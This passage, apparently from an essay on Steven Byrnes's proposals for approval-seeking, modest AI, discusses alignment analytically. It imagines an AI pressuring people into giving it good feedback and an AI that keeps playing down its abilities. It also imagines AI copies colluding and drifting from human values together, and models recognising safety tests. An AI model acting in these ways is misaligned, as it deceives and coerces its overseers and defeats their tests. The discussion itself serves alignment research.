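Even if an AI came to feel bad about boasting, its programmers would have to decide whether that feeling should keep changing with experience, and Byrnes finds both options hard to accept.

If it does keep changing, the feeling may fade once nothing bad follows a boast. A simple learning rule shows how quickly this could happen. Let w be how the AI feels about boasting, and let r be the reaction that a boast actually gets. After each boast, the feeling moves a tenth of the way towards the reaction:

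w′ = w + 0.1(r − w)

If the feeling starts at −1 and people have become too weak or too frightened to object (r = 0), it shrinks to about −0.35 after ten boasts and to almost nothing after fifty. If people flatter the AI instead (r = +1), it starts to enjoy boasting after seven. These numbers are invented. The feeling also fades only if the AI boasts or learns from imagining it. An AI that always avoided boasting might never discover that boasting had become safe, just as someone who always crosses the road to avoid a dog never finds out that it is friendly.

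Byrnes worries more that continued learning could make an AI's motives fit its reward function too well. He argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the AI could then exploit the function's errors. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the AI may force people to give it good feedback. With enough power and new technology, it would find more situations in which the reward no longer matched what its programmers intended.

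If the feeling stops changing at some point, that protects it from being corrupted by flattery but also keeps experience from correcting it. An AI whose trainers had rewarded it for playing down its abilities would keep doing so even when people urgently needed to know what it could do. The AI's concepts would also change as it learned, until the feeling no longer applied to the right things. For example, if an AI that had learned not to call itself better than others later ran as a thousand copies, it might not count one copy's praise of the rest as boasting.

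Byrnes leans towards letting the reactions keep changing, mainly because humans already live that way. He hopes an AI would use its foresight to preserve the values it considered important. A reader similarly suggested an AI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead and refuses those that end in something like torture. The reader added that the AI should keep some willingness to defer to human feedback, so that it doesn't just defend whatever values it started with.

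Byrnes's own theory gives some reason to doubt that hope. He argues elsewhere that people have little drive to protect values based on Approval Reward from change. Most people are happy for their values to change as they get older if the people they admire would approve. An AI with the same attitude might willingly give up its modesty if it came to admire conquerors. It would be safer if it valued other people's interests directly, because it would then have a reason to refuse that did not depend on whom it admired.

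### Would it care what humans think?

All of this assumes the AI wants human approval. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that birds have preferences too, but people don't worry about whether birds approve of their lunch. A superhuman AI might know exactly what people thought of it and care just as little about their approval.

Byrnes replied that the answer depends on design details that nobody has worked out. Programmers would be able to control some things in an AI that parents can't control in a child, such as whom it admires. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests doing this with software that recognizes particular people in video. This might solve the problem of the birds, but it would give whoever chooses those people a great deal of influence. An AI that admired only its company's executives might be modest only with them.

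The AI also has to recognize which beings have feelings that count. Byrnes thinks humans do this partly through innate responses to faces, voices and ways of moving, and that how they interpret these responses varies with their culture and whom they admire. An AI could go wrong by treating people as most people treat bacteria, or by spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Another reader feared something in between, an AI that sincerely considers itself kind and cares about everyone, but far less about those who are geographically or ideologically distant from it.

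A reader of *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* asked what would happen if copies of an AI wanted one another's approval instead of humans'. The copies might develop a strict humility norm among themselves and still drift away from human values together. Because they could enforce the norm on one another, it might last longer than one held by a single dominant AI, but it wouldn't protect anyone outside the group.

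Another objection is that if the admirer an AI imagines approves of the wrong things, the AI has no obvious way to find out. The reader who raised this also doubted that anyone doing serious work on philosophy or long-term strategy is driven mainly by an imaginary person's approval, since most seem to want the approval of their colleagues. Byrnes replied that he isn't proposing a finished plan, and that he cares less about what people mainly do than about what a brain can do. He thinks some people follow their self-image even when they are sure that those they care about most will despise them for it. If so, engineers can try to learn how that works. But he doesn't estimate how many such people there are, and people who follow their self-image in this way aren't always humble.

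### What today's language models can add

The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which have no hardwired Approval Reward. They learn first by imitating human writing, and Byrnes accepts that they therefore behave, to some extent, like people who want approval. He takes no side on whether this would last as they became more powerful, because he doesn't expect language models to reach AGI. Their rapid progress makes that prediction risky. If they do reach AGI, the evidence about how they behave becomes more important than his theory of the hypothalamus.

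Developers test how models behave before releasing them, but a model sometimes shows signs of recognizing the test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model, described it remarking that some scenarios looked like tests. A model that recognizes a test is in the same position as Kelman's students when they filled in the questionnaire that the speaker would see. Its good conduct could reflect compliance, but it doesn't prove that the model is pretending, since a model that had internalized a value would also follow it during a test.

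Even a test that the model didn't recognize wouldn't show how it would behave if it had power. A model that is harmless because it is weak may or may not stay harmless when it is strong, and the same is true of a hunter whose camp can still overpower him. Testing this directly would require giving a model so much power that nobody could punish it, and nobody could then stop it if it behaved badly.
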